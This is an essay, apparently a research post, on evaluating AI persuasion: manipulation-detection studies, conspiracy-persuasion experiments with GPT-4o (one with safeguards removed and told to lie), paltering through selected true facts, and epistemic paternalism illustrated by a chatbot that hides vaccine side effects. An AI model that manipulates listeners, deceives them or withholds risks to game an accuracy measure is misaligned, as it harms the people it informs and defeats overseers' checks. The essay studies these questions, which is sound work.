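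The researchers measured process harm by having a second language model check replies for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. They did this only for the policy conversations, where they had compared the second model's judgments with human ratings. The techniques appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not.

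The study measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards. One version used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the other, but the two did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. In finance, the version instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards. In health, it was better at reversing people's views, while the version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening them.

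Participants were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it maligned a group of people or made participants doubt their surroundings. If fear is ineffective, an AI rewarded for accuracy is less likely to learn to use it. But this is a correlation, and the model may have turned to fear when a participant was already resisting. The finding also comes from arguments about policy, which may differ from conversations about a danger to the listener's own health.

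*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared manipulation with belief change more directly. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or helpful, such as pointing out cheaper options. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

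The team then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, producing nine scores per conversation. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was just 0.137. The other eight correlations were within 0.05 of zero. Language models asked to predict a person's final rating did better, and their predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at about 0.38 to 0.46. The paper's abstract says that the models underestimated how much people would change, but its results are mixed. The average rating rose by 3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted a rise of about 2 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 predicted about 5 or 6.

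Both studies suggest that an overseer cannot use a manipulation detector to find out whether a person's beliefs have changed, or infer from a change of belief that the AI manipulated them. This weakens the argument that preventing harmful processes will also prevent most harmful outcomes, but not the argument that manipulation is wrong in itself, which is still a reason to measure process separately.

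Neither study shows whether manipulation made people's beliefs more or less accurate. Akbulut and colleagues counted movement towards the model's assigned goal, on policies with no agreed answer and on investment funds and supplements they had invented. In their comparison with detection methods, Shen and colleagues used only the size of each change, so moving 20 points towards the truth counted the same as moving 20 points away. Many of their statements, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests", are also not clearly true or false. To test the second premise of the objection, researchers would have to use questions with known answers and assign manipulative techniques at random.

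Developers have to set rules without that evidence. Akbulut and colleagues note that several developers now mention manipulation or related ideas in public documents, such as the specifications for how their models should behave. A ban on all emotional appeals would forbid showing a smoker an honest picture of a diseased lung. If a rule required only that the resulting beliefs be true, it would permit nightly reminders of the smoker's funeral. Allowing emotional appeals only when the emotion fits the facts would permit the picture and forbid the reminders, but it would add a standard for how beliefs are changed to the accuracy criterion.

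## True beliefs held for bad reasons, and methods that work equally well for falsehoods

People can reach a true belief for a bad reason. Suppose a man is unsure whether astronauts landed on the Moon. One chatbot tells him that observatories still bounce lasers off reflectors the astronauts left there. Another says the landings must have been real because hundreds of millions of people watched them on television, though a convincing fake could have drawn the same audience. A third offers no argument, but mentions the landings as a fact in every conversation until he stops doubting them.

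If all three chatbots raise his credence from 0.5 to 0.95, each reduces his squared error by 0.2475. Many philosophers would say that only the chatbot that told him about the reflectors gives him knowledge of the landings, and that the other two give him a belief that merely happens to be true. The accuracy criterion scores all three the same, so it leaves something out if knowledge is worth more than true belief.

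### The road to Larissa

Plato raised this question in the *Meno*. Socrates compares a guide who knows the road to Larissa with one who has never travelled it but has the right opinion about which way it goes. Both will get a traveller there. Socrates says that true opinions do nothing but good while they last, but "they don't hang around for long" unless a person ties them down with an account of why they are true (quoted by Axtell in *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* adds that if the road at first seems to lead the wrong way, someone with only a true opinion may lose confidence in that opinion.

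The man with the television argument could lose his belief in the same way. Suppose a colleague tells him that NASA filmed the landings in a studio, and that a studio film would have drawn the same audience. His credence in the landings might drop to 0.4, a squared error of 0.36. If he had heard about the reflectors instead, it might drop only to 0.9, an error of 0.01. An overseer who measured his beliefs a month after the conversation could therefore tell the two arguments apart. *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge* (Olsson, 2007) defends a modern version of Plato's point that true beliefs from a reliable source are more stable and so guide action better over time.

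On this view, the harm done by a bad reason depends on whether anyone challenges it. If the man never meets the colleague, or the chatbot repeats its claim every week, his belief may last just as long as a well-supported one.

### The swamping problem

A harder problem arises if we compare the beliefs while both are still held. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski likens them to two equally good cups of coffee. A reliable coffee machine is worth having because it makes good coffee, but a good cup is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

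Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, sets out the argument in two premises. If a property is valuable only as a means to some good, it adds no value to a thing that already has that good. According to veritism, good reasons are valuable from the standpoint of inquiry only as a means to true belief. So good reasons add no value to a belief that is already true. Philosophers call this the *swamping problem*, because the value of a belief's truth swamps the value of its source. The source also makes no difference to the formula for scoring a message, which uses only the listener's credences and the truth.

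Pritchard thinks the argument proves less than it seems to. Veritism is a claim only about the value a belief has for inquiry, and the premises show only that knowledge has no more of that value than true belief has. Knowledge could still be more useful than true belief, or a bigger part of a good life, and a veritist can accept this.

J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis object to the first premise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If a means adds nothing when the good is present, it should also add nothing when the good is absent. Good reasons would then add no value to any belief, true or false. A patient's careful interpretation of a misleading test would be no better than a wrong guess. Other philosophers dispute this reasoning, but it suggests that a principle that works for coffee may not work for beliefs.

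Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson give the best-known veritist reply. They argue that someone who forms beliefs by a reliable process can expect to form more true ones, just as someone with a reliable coffee machine can expect good coffee tomorrow. Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues explain in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem for Reliabilism* that this reply depends on four empirical assumptions. It would fail, for example, if people never used the same process twice.

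The reply is still incomplete, because the prospect of more good coffee doesn't improve the cup already on the table. This matters to a philosopher who wants to explain why this particular belief is better, but much less to a developer, who can count the later beliefs too. An overseer could test the man who heard the television argument on new claims, to find out whether he now accepts every claim that has a large audience.

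### Understanding

Pritchard himself thinks that some of what a good source provides is valuable even if it never leads to another true belief. His main example is understanding. A child can learn from a parent that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. But without some grasp of how faulty wiring can start a fire, the child knows the cause but doesn't understand why the house burned down.

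Pritchard argues that a flourishing life includes successes that take significant skill or overcome a significant obstacle. Raising an arm is not normally such a success, though it might be for someone recovering from an operation on that arm. He thinks understanding is always such a success, while knowledge often takes no effort. He thinks good parents recognise this, so although they sometimes just tell a child the answer, they guide the child to a good source and let the child work it out when they can.

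Truth and understanding can also conflict. Pritchard imagines hiding some feature of a person's surroundings because noticing it would make her doubt several truths. Hiding it maximises her true beliefs, but she may need to notice it to understand her situation.

This is a good argument for wanting AI systems to explain things, but a weaker one for requiring all their influence to produce understanding. For example, someone who asks when the last train leaves just wants to know the time and isn't looking to understand the timetable.

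### Nudging people towards the truth

Making a person's beliefs more accurate may leave them no better at thinking. Fratantonio (2024) considers this problem in *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, which examines interventions that veritists have defended as ways of giving people more true beliefs. In one of her cases, Peter is so scared of spiders that he always believes there are none around, even in a house full of webs. Jane clears away the webs and the spiders. Peter's belief is now true and fits the evidence, but the evidence isn't why he holds it.

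In another case, Jenny believes whatever she reads, including fantasy novels. Her parents leave her one fantasy book and a shelf of history books. She happens to pick up a history book and reads, and believes, that the Second World War ended in 1945. Unlike Peter, she bases her belief on good evidence. But many epistemologists would deny that she knows the date, because she could easily have picked up the fantasy book and believed that instead. If her parents remove the fantasy book, she plausibly does know the date, but she is still just as gullible and will believe any fantasy novel she reads at another library.

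An AI that filters what people read could do the same to its users. Their beliefs would be accurate as long as the filter worked, and testing those beliefs for accuracy wouldn't show how much they depended on the filter.

*Epistemic nudges*, a milder kind of intervention, steer people towards better beliefs by changing how information appears, without removing any. The philosopher Daniella Meehan argues that a nudge only masks bad habits of thought, as bubble wrap protects a glass vase without making it less fragile. She adds that nudges make people lazy, because people lose the ability to reason if they don't exercise it.

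Fratantonio finds these complaints hard to combine. If nudges cannot change how people tend to think, it is unclear how they could make anyone lazier, and if they can change it for the worse, they might also change it for the better. But both complaints could apply to the same nudge, which might leave Jenny as gullible as before while also giving her less practice at judging books.

Fratantonio's stronger point is that some nudges make people reflect. A picture of a fly in a urinal gets men to pay attention to their aim, and a teacher might prompt students to ask why they believe something. Whether this improves their thinking is an empirical question that Fratantonio does not claim to have settled, but she concludes that teachers may need different methods for giving students knowledge and for making them better thinkers. The same probably applies to AI systems, so a reward for accurate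 beliefs should not be expected to also produce better thinkers.

### Comparing two success rates

These arguments have a common remedy. The overseer judges the method of persuasion instead of the single belief it produced, by asking whether the method would have convinced the listener if the claim had been false. Goldberg makes a related argument in *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem*. He defends reliable processes by appealing to the *modal* properties of the beliefs they produce, meaning facts about what would have happened in other circumstances.

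A method of persuasion favours the truth if it convinces a larger share of listeners when the claim is true than when it is false. If the two shares are equal, the fact that the method convinced someone is no evidence that the claim is true.

Suppose an AI argues for 100 claims, half of them true, each to a different listener who initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5. The listeners it convinces move to 0.95, and the rest stay at 0.5.

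| Method | *s* | *f* | Convinced of a truth | Convinced of a falsehood | Average change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 60% | 60% | 30 | 30 | rises by 0.12 |
| Evidence listeners can check | 80% | 20% | 40 | 10 | falls by 0.03 |

Repetition does harm overall because a confident false belief reduces accuracy more than a confident true one improves it. If a method moves listeners from 0.5 to 0.95, *s* has to be at least 2.6 times *f* for average accuracy to improve. If it moves them only to 0.6, a ratio of just over 1.2 is enough. A method that barely favours the truth can therefore still improve accuracy if it leaves people only slightly more confident.

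If a developer tests the AI only on true claims, repetition that convinces 90% of listeners would score higher than evidence that convinces 80%, because *f* no longer affects the result. A reward for listener accuracy could therefore teach an AI methods that would work just as well for lies.

### Taking an AI's word for it

Applied strictly, this test would also rule out ordinary honest answers. When the television chatbot says that none of the three sets has 8K resolution, the buyer takes its word because she cannot see the feature table. She would have believed a false answer just as readily, so *s* and *f* are about equal, even though there is nothing wrong with the true answer.

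The solution is to count the chatbot's choice of what to say as part of the method. A chatbot that reports the table honestly would have said "yes" if one of the sets had been 8K, so it would not have convinced her of a falsehood. Fratantonio notes a similar difficulty in describing Jenny's method. It is reliable if described as believing what history books say, but not if described as believing whatever books she happens to come across.

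An overseer should choose which description to use based on how much is already known about the speaker. If there is good evidence that a chatbot reports what it finds, its choice of claims can count in its favour. If its honesty is in doubt, the overseer should assign it true and false claims and compare how often it persuades listeners of each. That comparison shows how much protection listeners would have if the chatbot were mistaken or lying.

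In the extreme case, an AI could convince anyone of anything during a friendly chat. It would succeed 100% of the time with both true and false claims, so the conversation would not help people tell them apart. The resulting beliefs would be accurate only when the AI chose to argue for something true.

People usually think a calm twenty-minute chat is a fair way to change someone's mind, while repeating a claim for days to someone deprived of sleep is brainwashing. Part of the difference may be that a calm chat often fails, which protects the listener. An AI that could get the results of brainwashing through a calm chat would remove that protection without breaking any rule about tone or pressure. A much weaker method also fails the test if it works equally well for true and false claims. If it convinces 30% of listeners either way, it gives them no more reason to believe the claim.

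### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring the two rates in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. Each then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued for or against the theory, and rated it again.

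Earlier work had examined persuasion in only one direction. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) tested whether a chatbot could talk believers out of a conspiracy theory. The Anti-Defamation League, which later tried the approach on antisemitic theories, describes the drops in belief as large and durable and attributes them mainly to the facts in the chatbot's replies. These results are encouraging, but they are evidence only about *s*.

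In the first of the 2026 studies, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed and told it that it could lie and invent evidence. In the second, they gave the standard model similar instructions. In the third, they told the standard model to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. Another AI system with web access rated the accuracy of the model's factual claims from 0 to 100.

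| Study | Participants | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | Accuracy of claims for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safeguards removed | 1,092 | rose 13.7 points | fell 12.1 points | 70 / 79 |
| 2: standard model | 814 | rose 11.9 points | fell 12.9 points | 77 / 89 |
| 3: accurate arguments only | 818 | rose 4.8 points | fell 11.2 points | 90 / 91 |

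In the first two studies, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The truth had one advantage in the first study, where 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it.

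Participants would not have known from their own impressions that they were being misled. In the first study, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said they had learned more from them. Their trust in AI also rose more after hearing the arguments for conspiracy theories.

After participants heard the case for a theory, the researchers told them that the AI had misled them, then used another chatbot to rebut its false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The false beliefs were easy to reverse, as Plato would have expected. But nobody tried to reverse the true beliefs with a misleading chatbot, so we don't know whether those would have been harder to reverse.

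The experiments treat conspiracy theories as false, which is a simplification. Costello and colleagues describe conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with little evidence, and acknowledge that some are true.

### Questions with known answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* avoids this problem by using questions with definite answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser who had to defend an assigned answer. The table shows how often participants switched when the adviser disagreed with their original answer.

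| Adviser and type of question | True answers (*s*) | False answers (*f*) | *s* / *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, questions participants felt unsure about | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.5, first conversation, questions they felt sure about | 84% | 57% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, questions they felt sure about | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Another participant, questions they felt sure about | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |

When participants felt unsure, true answers had no advantage. Their average confidence in these answers rose from 21% to 76%, on a scale where 0 means a guess, while the share who were right went from 51% to 47%. True answers did better when participants started out confident, perhaps because they knew enough to notice some flaws in a false argument. This is discouraging because people tend to ask an AI about things they don't know.

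Human advisers persuaded fewer people than GPT-5 did, but their success seemed to depend more on whether the answer was true. The gap was widest when they had to defend an answer they had not originally chosen. They then succeeded 74% of the time if the answer was true and 26% if it was false. People may simply be bad at arguing for falsehoods they don't believe. GPT-5's gap between true and false answers fell just short of statistical significance, but the experiment was too small to establish that it differs from the human gap.

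Some of the advantage of true answers seems to come from discussion. In another of the experiments, participants who received no feedback switched to true answers 81% of the time and to false ones 48% of the time after a conversation with the AI. When the AI gave its answer without an argument, the rates were 25% and 32%. The comparison is imperfect because each participant's adviser was always right or always wrong until the last question.

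That last question tested whether participants had learned when to trust the AI. The AI always defended a false answer, and participants had been confident of the true one. Among those who had been told the correct answer after each earlier conversation, 67% switched to the false answer if the AI had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, not a significant difference. So people can learn to trust a reliable AI, but they need to find out whether its earlier advice was right, and here that trust made them more likely to accept a false answer.

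Other experiments also give little reason to expect claims to be more persuasive just because they are true. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which language models were more convincing than people for both true and false statements. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

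### Requiring every statement to be true

The third conspiracy study suggests a simple way to make persuasion favour the truth. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, the amount it raised belief in conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.8, while the amount it lowered belief in them barely changed. Using average shifts in belief as a rough proxy for success rates, the ratio of *s* to *f* rose from about 1.1 to 2.3.

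Part of this improvement came from the model's reluctance to argue for the theories. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support one, it failed to do so. Sometimes it began by defending the theory and then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.8, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the rest. (Costello and colleagues describe the effect in those conversations as 67% smaller than in the second study, but their other figures fit a fall *to* about 67% of its earlier size.)

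When the model followed its instructions, the ratio was only about 1.4. Its claims for and against the theories were almost equally accurate, so it must have misled people mainly through how it chose and arranged true facts. Liang and colleagues found the same paltering in their simulated shop. It also appeared in the first study as well as the third. Although the model was free to lie in the first, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 13.4 points.

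A truth-only rule is therefore a partial substitute for a method that favours the truth. It works best when few true facts seem to support a false claim. It protects people less on topics like the assassination of John F. Kennedy, where decades of investigation have produced many odd but accurate details that an AI could select. To get closer to a truth-favouring method, the rule would also have to cover which facts the AI selects, for example by requiring it to include the strongest evidence against its conclusion.

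An overseer can test such a rule by repeating the design of these experiments, having the AI argue for both true and false claims under the rule and comparing how far people's beliefs shift. But a model that argues badly for falsehoods may be unable to defend them convincingly or merely unwilling to. The model in the third study was partly unwilling, and another model, or the same one after further training, might not be.

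## Paternalism: misleading people to make their beliefs more accurate

A rule that judges influence by whether it makes the listener's beliefs more accurate can permit deception, and an AI that tries to maximise accuracy may have to deceive. Tarsney gives the example of an AI that conceals evidence about the side effects of vaccines. Its listeners would overreact to the evidence, so hiding it leads them to the well-supported conclusion that vaccines are generally safe.

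Suppose a vaccine causes a severe allergic reaction in one person in 100,000, and the disease it prevents is far more dangerous. A woman asks a chatbot whether to get the vaccine. Two true claims matter here: she is safer with the vaccine than without it, and the vaccine can cause a severe reaction.

| | Credence that she is safer vaccinated | Credence that it can cause a severe reaction | Total squared error |
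|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| The chatbot gives her all the facts | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| It leaves out the reaction | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| It denies that there is a reaction | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

If the AI tells her the full facts, she learns about the reaction but becomes so frightened that her beliefs are less accurate overall. Leaving out the reaction makes them more accurate. The accuracy criterion therefore forbids the honest answer and permits the omission, and an AI choosing between them to maximise her accuracy would choose the omission.

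An outright lie fails the test if both claims count equally, but an overseer who weights beliefs by how much they matter to her decision would give more weight to the claim about her safety. If that claim counts more than 6.4 times as much as the other, the lie passes too. This matters if she asks directly about severe reactions and an evasive answer would alarm her.

A good explanation might solve the problem. If the chatbot compared the two risks and this raised her credence that she is safer vaccinated to 0.9, her total error would fall to about 0.01, the lowest of any outcome.

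### Withholding evidence from juries

Philosophers call this sort of interference *epistemic paternalism*. Ordinary paternalism, such as a seat-belt law, restricts people's choices for their own good, while epistemic paternalism interferes with how they find things out in order to improve their beliefs. Alvin Goldman introduced the term in a 1991 paper that defended some forms of it.

Goldman's main example was the American criminal trial, where the rules of evidence sometimes keep relevant information from jurors because it might mislead them. Pritchard quotes Goldman's explanation that the rules protect jurors from their own "folly", as parents keep dangerous toys away from children. For example, a judge may hide a defendant's past crimes because jurors would take them as stronger evidence of guilt than they are. Goldman proposed evaluating such practices by whether they lead to true beliefs.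 By that standard, the judge and the vaccine chatbot have the same defence, since each withholds a true and relevant fact from people who would give it too much weight.

The two cases differ in who benefits. Pritchard notes that the rules of evidence mainly benefit defendants, not jurors. Jackson, in *What’s Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, adds that judges care about jurors' beliefs mainly because they want to convict the guilty and free the innocent. If false beliefs produced fairer verdicts, a judge would probably stop caring whether jurors had true ones. Jackson finds similar practical aims behind Goldman's other examples, such as health classes that do not give drug pushers equal time. She suspects that people rarely interfere with someone's inquiry purely to improve that person's beliefs, though a professor teaching an abstract philosophical debate might.

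The comparison with juries therefore gives only limited support for misleading the woman about the vaccine. A juror has no strong claim to hear everything before judging someone else, but the woman is deciding about a risk to her own body.

### Conditions for justified interference

The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij counts a practice as epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and is meant to improve their beliefs or understanding (described in Croce 2018, *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*).

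Jackson argues that paternalism requires a lack of consent rather than a lack of consultation, because someone who asks for permission, hears "no" and interferes anyway is still being paternalistic. She also requires the interference to be intentional and significant, since otherwise a talkative neighbour who shares unwanted facts might count as a paternalist. Requiring intention makes her definition hard to apply to AI. If a developer rewards a chatbot for accuracy and it learns to omit side effects, the omission may not be intended by anyone, but it misleads the listener as much as a deliberate omission would.

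Ahlstrom-Vij sets two further conditions for an interference to be justified:

- Under the *burden-of-proof condition*, those who interfere must be able to show that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the alternatives.
- Under the *alignment condition*, any reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge must also favour the interference, or at least not count against it.

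A chatbot that hid the reaction from everyone would probably fail both conditions. Some listeners would have understood the risk, and they would lose a true belief for no benefit. The chatbot would also fail the alignment condition, because patients have a claim to know about a medical risk before accepting it, and that is a reason against hiding it.

Goldman thought that whoever controls the information must be an expert. Croce argues that expertise is neither enough nor necessary. In one of his examples, a leading mathematician advises a student to work through a famous solved problem himself, forgets her advice, and blurts out the solution a week later. She is an expert, but she has deprived him of the understanding he would have gained. In another, Emma knows that her colleague Frank is biased against female job applicants, so she removes the names from 200 CVs before he reads them. She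 can do this well without being an expert, because she has noticed his bias and knows how to correct for it.

Croce concludes that a justified interferer must be better placed than the other person to judge the matter, must decide to interfere through competent judgement rather than luck, and must understand what the person needs. The interferer must also weigh other downsides. If Frank already distrusted his colleagues and would resent the blind CVs, Emma's interference would no longer be justified.

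On this view, a chatbot may hide the reaction only if it knows both the medicine and how this particular woman would respond to the full facts. The case for the omission rests on a prediction that they would lower her credence in the vaccine's safety to 0.4. If they would have raised it to 0.9, the omission leaves her with a total error of 0.25 instead of 0.01.

### Bullock's dilemma

These conditions assume that improving a person's beliefs is a good enough reason to interfere. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks why it would be, and argues that both available answers cause problems.

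If accurate beliefs matter only because they make a person's life go better, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, which will sometimes justify making beliefs *less* accurate. Bullock gives the example of officials who exaggerate the dangers of drugs. If the exaggeration kept people off drugs and improved their lives, someone who values accuracy only for the sake of wellbeing could not object that it misinformed them. The same goes for a placebo that works only if the patient is deceived, or a flattering self-image that protects someone from depression. A defender of epistemic paternalism could insist on interfering only when it makes beliefs more accurate, but Bullock considers this as arbitrary as paternalism limited to dental health.

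Alternatively, accurate beliefs may have value apart from wellbeing. That value must then outweigh *personal sovereignty*, a person's right to decide matters that mainly affect them. Bullock imagines someone secretly playing physics lectures to a sleeper, who wakes up knowing quantum mechanics. The sleeper has no interest in physics, and the knowledge makes no difference to their life. Most people would think the sleeper has a legitimate complaint, which suggests that a gain in knowledge alone does not justify the interference.

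Bullock thinks Ahlstrom-Vij's alignment condition is too strict. In her example, Daphne is pregnant and fears that her child will have Tay-Sachs disease, but she has told her doctor that she no longer wants to know the result of her genetic test. The result is good news, and Bullock thinks the relief would probably justify telling her. But the alignment condition forbids it, because telling her would override her wishes. Every paternalistic interference denies people a say in whether it happens, so the condition would rule out all of them. Defenders of paternalism therefore cannot use the condition to avoid weighing the gain in knowledge against the loss of sovereignty.

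The dilemma applies to the vaccine chatbot. If its purpose is to protect the woman's health, then that purpose, rather than accuracy, justifies the omission, and it could also justify telling her that the vaccine is safer than the evidence shows. If its purpose is accuracy alone, it is concealing a medical risk to reduce her squared error by 0.09.

### Replies to Bullock

Bullock herself says the second half of the dilemma is not a devastating objection, and Croce (2020) tries to answer it in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*. He distinguishes sovereignty from another kind of autonomy, the ability to make rational choices and govern one's own life. He argues that improving someone's beliefs can outweigh their sovereignty if it also increases this ability.

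Croce's example is Sarah, who grew up in a village where everyone believes in conspiracy theories about the CIA. She asks her friend Mary not to discuss them. Mary invites her to dinner anyway and shows her the evidence against the theories, along with articles about how closed communities sustain such beliefs. He considers this justified even if Sarah becomes less happy, because she can now decide for herself how to live. The physics lectures remain unjustified because they do nothing for the sleeper's autonomy.

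This is a plausible defence of Mary, but it does not justify what the vaccine chatbot does. Mary overrides Sarah's wishes by giving her evidence, which Sarah can examine and reject. The chatbot withholds evidence from someone who wants it, which makes her less able to judge the risk for herself. Croce's argument also depends on Sarah having lacked some ability to direct her own inquiry. He admits that Sarah may therefore resemble the children and other less competent inquirers whom Bullock set aside as easier cases.

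Pang (2024), in *Epistemic Paternalism and Political Normative Epistemology*, challenges the first half of the dilemma by arguing that Bullock's idea of wellbeing is too narrow. If true beliefs are part of a flourishing life and not just a means to one, promoting them can serve a person's wellbeing and still be a distinctively epistemic aim. But Bullock explicitly allows that true beliefs may be part of wellbeing. The problem Bullock raises remains, because one part of a good life can conflict with another. A patient who benefits from a placebo gains some health but loses some knowledge, and someone who cares about both still has to choose between them.

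### Effects on other beliefs

Even someone who accepts epistemic paternalism in principle may doubt that anyone can do it well. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that evidence about one question usually bears on others too, so withholding it can do unintended harm.

In the main example, Mustard correctly believes that Wadsworth killed Green, and wants to convince Peacock. He doesn't tell her that Scarlett was seen leaving the house that evening, because he fears she would suspect the wrong person. But unlike Mustard, Peacock knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If he had told her about the sighting, she would have worked out that Scarlett was helping Wadsworth with an insurance fraud.

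The vaccine could have a similar effect. Suppose the woman is one of the few who react badly to it, and her throat begins to swell an hour after the injection. If she had known this reaction was possible, she might have had a credence of 0.9 that the vaccine was the cause. Without that knowledge, she might have a credence of 0.2 and go to bed. Her squared error on this question is then 0.64 instead of 0.01, and the mistake could kill her. An overseer who scored her beliefs at the end of the conversation would miss this error, because the question had not yet come up.

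To avoid such effects, a paternalist would need to know what else the listener knows and have expertise on every question the hidden evidence might affect. Joshi thinks this is rarely possible for matters of public policy, where one question draws on many specialised fields. He allows exceptions for cases like a maths teacher with young pupils. He also defends the jury rules, because a correct verdict matters far more than any side effects on jurors' other beliefs, and jurors can look up whatever they like after the trial.

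Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, also accepts the jury rules but resists extending them to the public. Jurors have a fixed question to answer, while most people's questions change as they learn. Simpson imagines a library visitor looking for books on the Vietnam War. Someone well read on the subject hides an unreliable book from her. Hiding it may help her answer her original question, but she might have later become interested in war photography or French colonial architecture, and the flawed book might have been a good place to start.

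Simpson's remedy is to ask people what they want to know, which turns the interference into ordinary help. This is hard for a lawmaker regulating information for a whole country, but a chatbot could easily ask the woman whether she wants to hear about rare risks and how she would like them explained.

### One false belief for ten true ones

The vaccine omission leaves a gap in the woman's knowledge, but the accuracy criterion can also permit an AI to instill a false belief if enough true ones follow. Bullock mentions a classroom practice known as "lying to children", in which a teacher might present Newtonian mechanics as a complete account of motion to make quantum mechanics easier to learn later. Suppose this raises a student's credence in the false claim from 0.5 to 1, which adds 0.75 to her squared error. If the lesson eventually raises her credence in ten true claims from 0.5 to 1, it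 removes 2.5. Her total error falls by 1.75, so the criterion permits the lie.

Philosophers have discussed a similar trade within a single person's thinking. In an example that grew out of Roderick Firth's work, an atheist scientist can get a research grant from a religious foundation only by sincerely coming to believe in God. The grant would pay for research leading to many true beliefs. If God does not exist, the scientist would be accepting one false belief to gain many true ones.

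Hilary Greaves devised a case in which Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is *q*, each of them will come out to play with probability 1 − *q*/2.

If Emily believes what she sees, *q* is 1 and each of the ten children has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best credence in each of these events is then 0.5, which gives an expected squared error of 0.25 each and 2.5 in total. If she instead becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, her error on that claim is 1, but all ten children will come out, and she can be certain of this and have no error on those claims. Her total error is then 1, so under a rule that minimises total error, she should disbelieve her own eyes. The same would be true with only five children in the summerhouse.

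Most people think that Emily should believe there is a child in front of her. Selim Berker explains this by arguing that such sums ignore the *separateness of propositions*. The name echoes a well-known complaint against utilitarianism, that it ignores the separateness of persons by allowing one person to suffer so that others can gain. In Berker's view, what Emily should believe about the child depends on the evidence about that child, not on gains elsewhere.

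The analogy with persons is imperfect because someone who suffers for the benefit of others gets nothing in return, whereas all eleven beliefs are Emily's, and she might welcome the trade. Berker's objection also concerns what a person should believe, while the accuracy criterion concerns what a speaker may do. A teacher can agree that beliefs should follow the evidence and still wonder whether a simplification will help the class. But the objection does identify what is wrong with the result, which is that the student ends up certain of something false because she trusted a teacher who knew it was false.

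An overseer could try to prevent such trades by testing each belief separately and forbidding any message that makes one of them less accurate. This would stop the teacher from presenting Newtonian mechanics as complete. It would also stop the chatbot from denying the allergic reaction, since the denial lowers the woman's credence in a true claim from 0.5 to 0.1.

However, testing each belief separately still gives the wrong answer about the omission. Leaving out the reaction passes because it improves her belief about safety and does not change her belief about the reaction. Telling her the full facts fails because it makes her belief about safety less accurate. The rule would also block many other honest messages, because almost anything a person learns can make some other belief slightly less accurate.

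The overseer could instead compare each belief with what the woman would have believed after a candid answer. The omission would then fail the test, because she would have learned about the reaction from a candid answer. But this baseline works only because the overseer has already made a judgement about process, that candour is the proper standard.

### One AI and millions of listeners

Most of these examples involve one person interfering with another, or a court with a jury. Ahlstrom-Vij considers a much larger case, which Bullock quotes, in which a government with complete control of the news media and schools removes all misleading information from public view. Citizens' beliefs might become far more accurate, but Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that there could be very strong reasons against giving a government so much control.

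A widely used AI could have comparable influence without controlling any newspapers or schools. Tarsney says that language models can tailor messages to millions of people and talk with all of them at once. He argues that societies can tolerate mild deception between humans because people expect it and adjust for it, and because no one is vastly better at persuasion than everyone else. Both may be untrue of AI. Tarsney also says he follows navigation apps so blindly that they could easily send him past particular billboards without his noticing, and people may come to rely on AI assistants in the same way.

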